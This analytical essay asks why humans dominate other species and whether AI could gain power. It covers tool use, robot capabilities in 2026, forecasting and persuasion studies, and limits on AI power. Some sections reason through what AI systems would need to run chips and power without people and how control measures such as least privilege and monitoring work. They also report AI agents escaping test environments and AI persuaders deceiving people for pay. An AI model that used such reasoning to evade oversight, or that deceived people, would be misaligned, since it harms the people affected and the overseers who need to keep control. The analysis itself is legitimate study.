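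Iriki and Taoka (2012), in *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, propose that tools drove brain evolution. Japanese macaques don't normally use tools in the wild, but after two weeks of training they can use a rake to pull in food beyond their reach. Some brain cells that respond to the sight of objects near a monkey's hand then also respond to objects near the rake, as if the arm had grown. The grey-matter signal on the monkeys' brain scans rose by up to 23% in places. Monkeys trained with both a rake and a video monitor could go straight on to combining several tools.

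Iriki and Taoka suggest a feedback loop in which tools changed people's surroundings, the new surroundings favoured brains that handled tools well, and those brains produced more tools. They describe the argument as speculative. A monkey's offspring don't inherit the effects of its training, so natural selection would have had to favour animals born more ready to learn, over many generations. Training monkeys to use a rake for two weeks can't show that this selection happened.

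### Clever animals with other bodies

If the practical claim is right, clever animals with unsuitable bodies should have little effect on their surroundings. Dolphins fit this prediction well. Bottlenose dolphins have brains slightly larger than ours, live for decades and learn from their mothers. In Shark Bay, Western Australia, some wear sponges to protect their beaks while they search the seabed for fish. It is hard to see how they could do much more with a beak and flippers. They also can't make fire under water, so even a dolphin as intelligent as a human could not smelt copper. But we don't know whether dolphins would build anything if they had hands.

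Elephants live on land, and their trunks can lift a tortilla chip without breaking it. They have long lives, close families and brains about three times as heavy as ours. They could probably hold a stone hammer or feed a fire, yet their tools don't go much beyond branches for swatting flies. A good manipulator and a big brain are evidently not enough for more advanced toolmaking. However, most of an elephant's brain cells are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps to control movement, so its brain may be less suited to reasoning than we would expect from its weight.

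New Caledonian crows show that an animal can make tools without hands. They cut hooks from twigs with their beaks, and in experiments published in 2018 some of them joined short pieces into a pole long enough to reach food. But a crow weighs about 300 grams and could hardly fell a tree, even if it were intelligent enough to invent an axe.

An octopus has eight arms lined with suckers, and some octopuses carry coconut shell halves to use as shelters. Most live only a year or two, and mothers die at about the time their eggs hatch. A young octopus therefore has no parent to learn from, and its mother's discoveries are lost. Of these four animals, the octopus most strongly supports the view that culture is what matters.

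None of this shows which animals are more intelligent. The historian of science Amanda Rees points out that researchers' tests favour species that, like people, rely on sight and something like hands, although whales, dolphins, crows and octopuses have all done strikingly well on them.

The best reply to the practical claim is that a suitable body makes the human advantage possible but is not enough to produce it. Chimpanzees live on land and have hands good enough to crack nuts with stones. Human hands were much the same for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a furnace. The body matters even less for an individual who lives among other people and their machines. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. The physicist Stephen Hawking did much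 of his work when he could barely move. Physical work still has to be done, but the person or machine doing it can be different from the one doing the thinking.

### Whether thought needs a body

Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find every word defined only by other words they didn't know. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this example in 1990 to explain the symbol grounding problem, which is that symbols seem to have no meaning for a system unless some of them connect to things outside it. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as this learner.

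The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. On their account, people say that prices "rise" because, as children, they saw the level go up whenever someone poured more water into a glass. Pinker also thinks that people reuse their mental abilities for handling space and force to think about abstract things, but Lakoff and Johnson go further and hold that reason itself takes its form from the body.

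Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, reached a similar conclusion from engineering. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he urged researchers to build simple robots that cope with the real world before trying to program abstract thought. Evolution took billions of years to produce animals that see and move well but very little time to add reasoning, so he thought reasoning must be fairly simple once perception and movement are in place.

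The strongest reply is that machines without bodies now reason extremely well. Binder mentions that they produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstract reasoning requires a body of one's own. A defender of grounding can answer that the models get their grounding from the people who wrote their training text, all of whom had bodies. That is probably true, but it concedes that secondhand grounding is enough for abstract reasoning. People blind from birth likewise know a great deal about colour from conversation, although they have other senses.

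Machines also seem able to learn physical skills from human experience. The robotics company Generalist trained the base model for *GEN-1* without any robot data, using recordings from devices people wore during everyday activities. After training on about an hour of robot data for each task, robots running GEN-1 folded boxes, packed phones and serviced robot vacuums with 99% success. Models without the earlier training averaged 19%. Generalist takes the embodied view that machines will make sense of written knowledge only through experience of the physical world, but its result suggests that this experience can come from human bodies instead of the machine's own.

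*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists grounding as one of 23 separate requirements for general intelligence and argues that larger models alone can't meet them all. Bakshi includes a requirement only if a system without it would be unable to acquire some whole class of skills. This is a sensible test. Systems without grounding now seem able to learn mathematics and programming, but they might still be unable to learn physical work.

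In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, Bruiger (2021) says that even a robot isn't truly embodied, because nothing matters to it. He thinks an organism has goals of its own because it has to keep itself alive in an environment that could kill it. In his view, a machine with no stake in its own survival is a tool, and its intelligence belongs to its designers. He may be right about goals, but his argument doesn't limit what the tool can do. Bruiger also warns that a machine with a real stake in its survival might be impossible to control.

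### What robots can do at the end of 2026

Factories had about 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). They installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026) reports that companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement in a place built around them, so these totals are weak evidence of how well machines cope with anything unfamiliar.

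In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) surveyed the evidence on robots that act without human control for the research group Epoch AI. They found that, as of February 2026, robots that mainly navigate were already in commercial use, while most robots that handle objects were still in the laboratory.

| Task | Reliability | Speed | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% | Close to human | Commercial use |
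| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% | About 4 times slower | One-hour demonstration |
| Household challenges such as using a key | About 52% on average | About 5 times slower with the key | Laboratory |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | No robot has done the whole task | – | Early research |

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign that robots are held back by their control programs rather than their arms. It tested ten programs on 18 tasks for pairs of robot arms, including stacking bowls, plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and putting the cap on a pen. Each program had ten attempts at each task. The best succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts, or 23 out of 180, and the worst never succeeded. People who steered the same kinds of arms by remote control succeeded every time, so the arms could do the work. These people were experts, however, each with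 more than 1,500 hours of practice.

Chen and colleagues ran 42 further tasks in simulation, where the best program succeeded 8.8% of the time and people succeeded 76% of the time. On the tasks designed to test robustness, varying the background, lighting and clutter cut that program's score from about 22 out of 100 to less than 2.

GEN-1 wasn't among the programs they tested, and the difference between its 99% and their 12.8% is probably due largely to the choice of tasks. Generalist picked simple tasks and says that some others it tried fell short of 99%. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) says general-purpose robots still struggle in ordinary settings, where camera angle, table height and the wording of instructions vary, and criticises the field for judging robots on a handful of trials.

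Humanoid robots attract the most publicity, but few do productive work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of the year. More than 60% went to entertainment, research or collecting training data, while manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that counts almost twice as many from China alone, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) cites a firm that classes over 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial. Part of the disagreement may be over whether robots hired out for entertainment, such as dancing at a shopping centre, count as commercial.

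Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for a child-sized one from the Chinese company Unitree. He calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it ran day and night and worked as fast as the $30-an-hour worker it replaced. At a fifth of the speed and 20 hours a day, it would take about eight months, which is still a very good investment if the robot can do the job.

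Driverless cars are further along. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, either carrying passengers or on the way to them. In the company's own comparison, they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Laboratories are partly automated too. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed some 36,000 chemical mixtures for making proteins, which Ginkgo's robots tested, and had cut the cost of production by 40%. People still prepared and handled the ingredients.

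### Why dexterity lagged behind reasoning

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play draughts or pass intelligence tests at an adult level far more easily than they could see and move like a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation resembles Brooks's. Evolution has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless and we don't notice how much computation they take. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard.

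A shortage of data is probably as important. People have written down an enormous amount of reasoning, but hardly anyone has recorded how hard to grip a wet plate. Generalist had to collect its half a million hours of physical activity itself. Errors also build up over a long job. If a robot gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it will finish a 20-step job only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%. Mistakes are also harder to recover from in physical work than in writing a proof, because a robot that drops a glass has to sweep it up and can't just start again.

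At the end of 2026, machines are still less dexterous than people. The gap has nearly closed for some simple jobs in prepared surroundings, but it remains very wide for unfamiliar jobs.

Binder expects AGI to close the rest of the gap. He argues that remote work includes animation and mechanical engineering, and that a system that has mastered these must already understand space, forces and real-time control. He also argues that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have operated machines remotely since the 1940s, and the RoboDojo results support him on this. His claim about remote work is weaker, because today's models reason very well but control robots poorly, and an animator doesn't have to respond to a mug as it slips. His conclusion also depends on defining AGI as able to do all remote work.

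### Acting through people and existing machines

An AI system doesn't need a robot if it can get a person to do the job. Luna, the agent that managed the shop in San Francisco, relied on staff to fill the shelves. Many businesses would also do physical work for a stranger. A machine shop, for example, will cut a metal part from an emailed drawing without asking what the part is for.

*The Industrial Explosion* estimates how much this could achieve if AI were good enough to direct the whole workforce. AI instructions might make each manual worker twice as productive, and better management might triple what organisations get done. The number of manual workers might also double, presumably as people lost office jobs. Together, these changes would multiply today's physical output by 12, which the paper rounds to about ten. The factors are guesses, and Luna's record as a manager gives little reason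 to trust the one for better management. But if they are even roughly right, AI could transform the physical world before robots can do simple manual tasks such as plugging in a charger.

Software can also run machines that people have already built. The computer worm Stuxnet is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010 by changing their speed. In December 2015 hackers used the control system of Ukraine's power grid to cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored the supply within hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. Breaking a machine remotely is much easier than repairing one. An AI system that controlled a power grid could do enormous harm through software alone, but it would still need somebody to replace a burnt-out transformer.

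### What AI would need to supply its own chips and power

AI systems run on chips and electricity that people make and maintain. To do without human labour, they would need machines for all of the following jobs.

1. *Repairs in the data centre.* When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault put a chip out of action for good, about 62% of the chips would still work after five years. Many faults need only a restart, but cooling pumps and cables fail too. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had even attempted to connect the cables inside an ordinary desktop computer.
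2. *Electricity.* A gas-fired power station needs a steady supply of fuel and the people who maintain its pipeline. Solar panels can last 25 years or more with little attention, but their batteries and electronics wear out sooner, and somebody has to clear up after storms.
3. *New chips.* The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. It depends on lithography machines with around 100,000 parts each, and on suppliers of very pure chemicals and gases. Robots would have to run all of those businesses, along with the mines and refineries behind them.
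4. *New robots.* The robots have to replace themselves before they wear out, and have time left over for everything else.

Some invented numbers show what the last condition requires. Suppose a robot works 7,000 hours a year at a fifth of human speed, which equals 1,400 hours of human work. Building and maintaining it takes 2,000 hours of human-speed work, counting everything from mining onwards, and it lasts five years. Replacing and maintaining it therefore takes 400 hours a year, leaving 1,000 for other work. If supplying the chips and power takes 10 million hours a year, about the work of 5,500 full-time employees, then 10,000 robots can keep the system going. At a tenth of human speed, each robot has only 300 hours to spare, and the system needs about 33,000 robots. If robots work at a fifth of human speed but wear out after a year, each takes 2,000 hours to replace and does only 1,400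 hours of work, so no number of robots is enough.

The number of robots needed is D/(w − h/T), where D is the work that the chips and power require each year, w is the work one robot does in a year, h is the work it takes to build and repair a robot, and T is its life in years. This holds only if robots can do every job. If there is one they can't do, the system stops when the spare parts supplied by that job run out.

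Binder plays down the tasks that machines can't do. If people had to keep doing one task in 20, he says, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good argument about growth if people keep working, but it doesn't apply to a system that has to manage without them, because such a system needs the last 5% of tasks done as much as the rest.

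No robots at the end of 2026 come close to meeting these conditions. AI systems that somehow got rid of people today would lose their electricity fairly soon and their chips over the following years. But being needed doesn't put people in charge, just as farmers don't rule the cities that depend completely on them.

### How fast robot production could grow

Under ordinary growth, forecasters expect few robots compared with the number full automation would require. The International Federation of Robotics expects annual installations of industrial robots to reach 806,000 in 2029. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoid robots shipped by 2030.

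In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work and demand soared at the end of 2027. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The tightest limit on making more is the supply of precision gearboxes, which let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million gearboxes of one important type each year, and a simple humanoid needs six, so there would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year even if no other industry bought any. More dexterous hands would need many more gearboxes.

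New factories take six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Very rapid expansion is possible: in the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. These figures assume that people do the work, and leave out robots that build robots.

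Binder uses government tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could copy itself with no new technology. He estimates that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

The reason is that today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output, since building factories is pointless without workers to staff them. Robots remove that limit. As a much simplified example, suppose an economy's yearly output is as large as everything it already has. If it reinvests all of that output, it doubles in a year. If it reinvests half, it grows by 50% a year and doubles in about 20 months, which is also Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half.

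| Estimate | Main assumption | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | The present market develops | Over 510,000 humanoids by 2030 |
| Denain and Rivière | Demand soars at the end of 2027, and people run the factories | 1.5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |
| *The Industrial Explosion* | AI supplies the thinking and robots build robots | Robot numbers double in about a year at first, compared with six years for the latest doubling |
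| Binder | Robots do all physical work | Physical output doubles about every year |

The estimates of yearly doubling apply only once robots can do the work. Binder expects a slower build-up, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and two more to double again. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical growth will start later and be slower than growth in AI software, because robot technology improves less quickly and robots take longer to copy than programs do. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the estimate of yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation.

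The arithmetic behind these estimates seems sound, and a tenfold error in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change Binder's result. His assumption that machines will be able to do nearly everything that 402 industries now pay people to do is more open to doubt. The best program in RoboDojo failed all ten of its attempts to plug in a charger.

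## The view that power comes from tools that people will still hold

People can't lift a steel beam by hand, but with cranes they build skyscrapers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to add to human power in much the same way. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades and with people still in control.

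### From power to control

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the effects of AI depend on power rather than intelligence, which they consider poorly defined, especially as a comparison between species. People today differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they have more power because they have more knowledge and better tools.

In his online book *Better without AI* (2023), the former AI researcher David Chapman makes the related argument that human power kept growing long after human brains had stopped changing.

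If people became powerful by using new tools, they can use AI as well. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an AI system should be compared with a person who also has AI, rather than with a person working alone. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than a person who has AI.

The last part of the argument is about whether growing capability might give AI systems more power, and whether that might lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they would rather limit AI systems' power than try to give them good goals. People who fear superintelligence usually try to give a very capable system good goals because they doubt that anyone can stop it from gaining power.

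An AI agent that pays a company's bills may be able to devise an ingenious fraud. But if the bank lets it pay only approved suppliers, and no more than £5,000 a day, the company can't lose more than £5,000 before someone reads the next morning's statement. Engineers call giving a system only the access its job requires "least privilege". Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend audits, live monitoring, reversible actions, and automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would soon start approving them without checking, or the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor.

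They expect people to have time to build these safeguards. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. They also expect companies to be slow to trust AI with important decisions. If a firm sent a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, the firm would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

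The history in this argument compares people with earlier people, so, like the argument from culture, it doesn't explain why chimpanzees fell so far behind. All the tools in that history also needed a user. A crane, for example, can't decide to put up a building. An AI agent could be either the tool or the user, because it can operate other software, hire people and direct other AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although armed force is one of the main ways people take power from one another.

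### Whether AI forecasts better than people

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will far outperform people at relatively few real-world mental tasks. They think that at many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit. They therefore made two testable predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, and that it would not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests.

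Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon becomes superintelligent, disputed this in a reply. He argued that evolution on the African savannah did not select people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered him later in 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They said that the limit they meant depends on training, data and tools rather than biology, and that it can move. In their view, a huge amount of computation brings little benefit in forecasting, unlike in chess, and a trained team with fairly simple software can already achieve nearly all the accuracy possible.

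When the essay was written, people were clearly better than AI at forecasting. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that then occurs scores 0.04. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters scored 0.081 and beat every model. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put their lead over the best models at 0.017, about a year of AI progress, and estimated that AI would catch up around November 2026.

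It happened a little sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above superforecasters on questions from prediction markets, which often require judgement about one-off events.

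This comparison is imperfect because the superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the new models answered, so the institute has to adjust for how hard the questions were. According to *The copier line*, a forum post, the human score also gives 57 market questions as much weight as 521 questions generated from databases.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a better comparison, because a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and p is the probability the professionals gave to it. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

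| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, that figure was 99.7%. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the spring result, based on 99 shared questions, was too close to show which team was better. The summer result was closer still. Professionals took nine of the top ten individual places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The questions also covered subjects far from geopolitics, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver.

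So the forecasting prediction has held, but only just. If people are close to the limit, the bots' score should stay near zero as models improve, and a rise well above zero would mean Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. Two seasons are too few to tell which is happening. Some close observers of the field have already changed their minds. In 2025 the forecasting writer Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says that they are now close, though he works with Preseen, a company that sells AI forecasts.

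AI forecasting could change who has power even if it never gets more accurate than it is now, because it is cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes paying $8 to ask an AI forecaster for the probability that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Five minutes later it gave 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A government department that could not afford a team of superforecasters for every decision could afford an AI forecast for each one. Alexander also met a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. This is impressive but weaker evidence, since traders who lose money are less likely to report it.

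### Whether AI persuades better than people

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked British participants to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI model or a person for about 14 minutes, and then rate their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

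| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, points | AI's lead, points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, chose the topics, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. No one in these studies beat the AI average by more than chance would explain.

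The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Narayanan and Kapoor had acknowledged that machines win at tasks where speed matters, which they thought were few, but persuasion by text appears to be one of them.

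Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act against their own interests. In the final study of the series, AI was more than three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had objected to an earlier test of this kind because people often give to charity willingly.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that talking to an AI model raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Instructing the model to supply plenty of information worked best for changing opinions but was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. We therefore can't infer how large AI's lead would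 be in changing behaviour from its lead over human debaters in changing minds.

Experiments with participants' own money come nearer to the prediction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance section, people who had talked to the model were more likely to stake a small bonus on an investment plan than people who had read one-sided information cards. In the health and public policy sections, the model had no significant effect on how people used their bonuses. As far as participants knew, the staked money might have grown, so staking it wasn't plainly against their interests. The experiment also didn't include human persuaders.

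The closest test is a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). The study paid people for correct answers and paid human persuaders to steer them towards an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. When the assigned answer was wrong, people followed the advice of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46% of the time and that of a human persuader 35% of the time. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, compared with 62% for those with a deceptive human adviser and 55% for those with a deceptive Claude, so following the AI cost them money.

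This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. The human persuaders were ordinary paid participants with no special training. The quiz takers also didn't know that they were acting against their interests, though victims of fraud don't know that either. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, mainly because the quiz takers learned from experience not to believe its wrong answers.

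Trust might last longer in a friendlier setting. In *romance-baiting*, a scammer spends weeks winning someone's affection before asking for money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a week-long experiment in which 46% of people did a task when an AI partner asked them to, compared with 18% when the partner was human. Criminal gangs now use trafficked or coerced workers to run dozens of these conversations. With AI they would need far fewer workers, so scams could spread even if the AI were no more persuasive than the people it replaced.

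Nobody has yet compared AI with trained persuaders on a request that would clearly hurt the person who agreed to it. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment with serious stakes, so the prediction may never be fully tested in its exact form. The available results suggest the prediction will fail, but all these experiments paid people to listen. Outside the laboratory, AI first has to get someone's attention, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened when they wrote their guide.

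### What a person adds

Chess is the hardest case for the comparison between AI and people who use AI. In 1998 Garry Kasparov began promoting a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. At first the combination worked very well. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that included grandmasters with their own computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in which position. Programs then improved so much that they no longer needed human help. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a person in such a team can now hardly do better than defer to the machine.

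That doesn't contradict their claim, because a player who copies every move from the program is exactly as strong as the program. But the same is true of any task, however good the machine gets, so the comparison can't show whether the person contributes anything. To find that out, we have to compare the person with AI against the AI alone.

Suppose an AI system answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person reverses ten of its answers. If she picks them at random, she spoils 9.5 correct answers on average and corrects 0.5 wrong ones, so the score drops to 86. Reversing answers raises the score only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong. Since only 5% of the system's answers are wrong, she has to be more than ten times as good as chance at spotting them. If the system is right 99% of the time, she has to be more than 50 times as good. Even someone who knows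 a great deal about the subject can fall short of that.

Real studies show the same pattern. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI helped most when the person was better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Combinations did relatively well at creating things such as text and images, and relatively badly at making decisions. The experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, so AI has probably become better than people at many more tasks since.

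No one has counted the fields that are now like chess. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is one, because a person couldn't do it unaided even with unlimited time. Persuading a stranger by text is probably another, because a canvasser could match the AI only by pasting in its replies. Nobody has yet shown whether a professional forecaster makes the best bots better or worse. People still contribute a lot to most physical work, where robots lag far behind, and to running a shop, judging by how often the staff of Andon Market overruled its AI manager. There are more exceptions like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but they are far from the whole economy.

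### Directing tools that people can't check

A person who can't improve a tool's answers may still be in charge of it. Passengers choose where to fly without knowing how to land a plane. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's work to shift toward specifying what they want, with AI systems working out how to do it.

How much control people keep by holding the tools depends on how soon they can see the results. A chess player who follows a program's advice finds out within hours whether she has won. A minister who follows an AI system's advice on pensions may have to wait 20 years to see the results, and even then she won't know how a different policy would have turned out. She can reject the advice, but she would seldom have grounds to do so.

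Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could monitor more capable ones. This should work well where a violation is easy to define, such as a payment above a limit, but it is harder to see how a simple system could audit pension advice that is beyond the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that control is much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion are unfounded. AI can now out-argue champion debaters by text, so a supervisor who discusses a decision with an AI system might be talked out of a sound objection. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found that shorter, slower messages removed the AI's advantage without making the model less capable, which is the kind of safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

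Governments can limit power in the same way, and on a much larger scale. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). The withdrawal didn't change the models' abilities, but customers couldn't use them for 19 days, until Anthropic restored them on 1 July. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can intervene between capability and power.

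It is weaker evidence that they could do so when it mattered most. The government gave an order to a company, and the company obeyed. The government didn't have to overcome resistance from the models, and it couldn't have recalled a model that anyone can download and run. The method was also closer to nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands, than to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They oppose nonproliferation because it concentrates power. Outside control succeeded in this case, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into other systems.

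In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers have mistaken them for sceptics about AI progress. They never predicted that capability would stall, so neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in law, institutions and the time it takes people to change how they work, so an AI system couldn't remove them by improving its own design. They add that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, even without first giving it the right goals. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself repeatedly.

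The thesis doesn't depend on how capable AI is, so the speed at which people hand over real work is a better test of it than capability. The guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. The handover has been much faster at the companies that build AI, where researchers now write little of their own code. These companies also build many of the limits meant to keep AI systems in check, so AI is probably writing some of the software that enforces those limits.

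## Experiments on individual reasoning and social learning

Pinker and Boyd disagree about how much of human technology required someone to understand it, and how much came from people simply copying whatever worked best. Psychologists have studied this by comparing young children with other animals, and by asking groups of adults to improve an object a little at a time.

### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

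Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children who had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. They expected the children to outperform the apes only in the social skills that help a child learn from other people. If people were simply more intelligent than apes, the children should have done better on all the tasks.

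In one physical task, an experimenter hid food under one of three cups and then swapped the cups. In another, she shook a cup so the food inside rattled. The social tasks included following a person's gaze, using a pointing finger to find food, and getting food out of a tube after watching someone do it.

Children and chimpanzees both scored 68% on the physical tasks, while orangutans scored 59%. On the social tasks, children scored 74%, chimpanzees 36% and orangutans 33%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for exchanging knowledge, and found no support for the idea that the human mind is better at every kind of task.

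A few trials had a large effect on these averages. The causality tasks included a single trial in which the subject had to pull in food with a stick, and 74% of chimpanzees managed it but only 23% of children. The children did better on the other three causality tasks: finding food from a rattle (85% against 61% for chimpanzees), finding it from the bump it made under a cloth or board (83% against 68%), and choosing a tool that would work (71% against 61%). Without the stick trial, the children's average on causality would have been 80%, against 63% for chimpanzees. This matters because, according to the cognitive niche hypothesis, causal reasoning is the very thing people are good at. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as one example.

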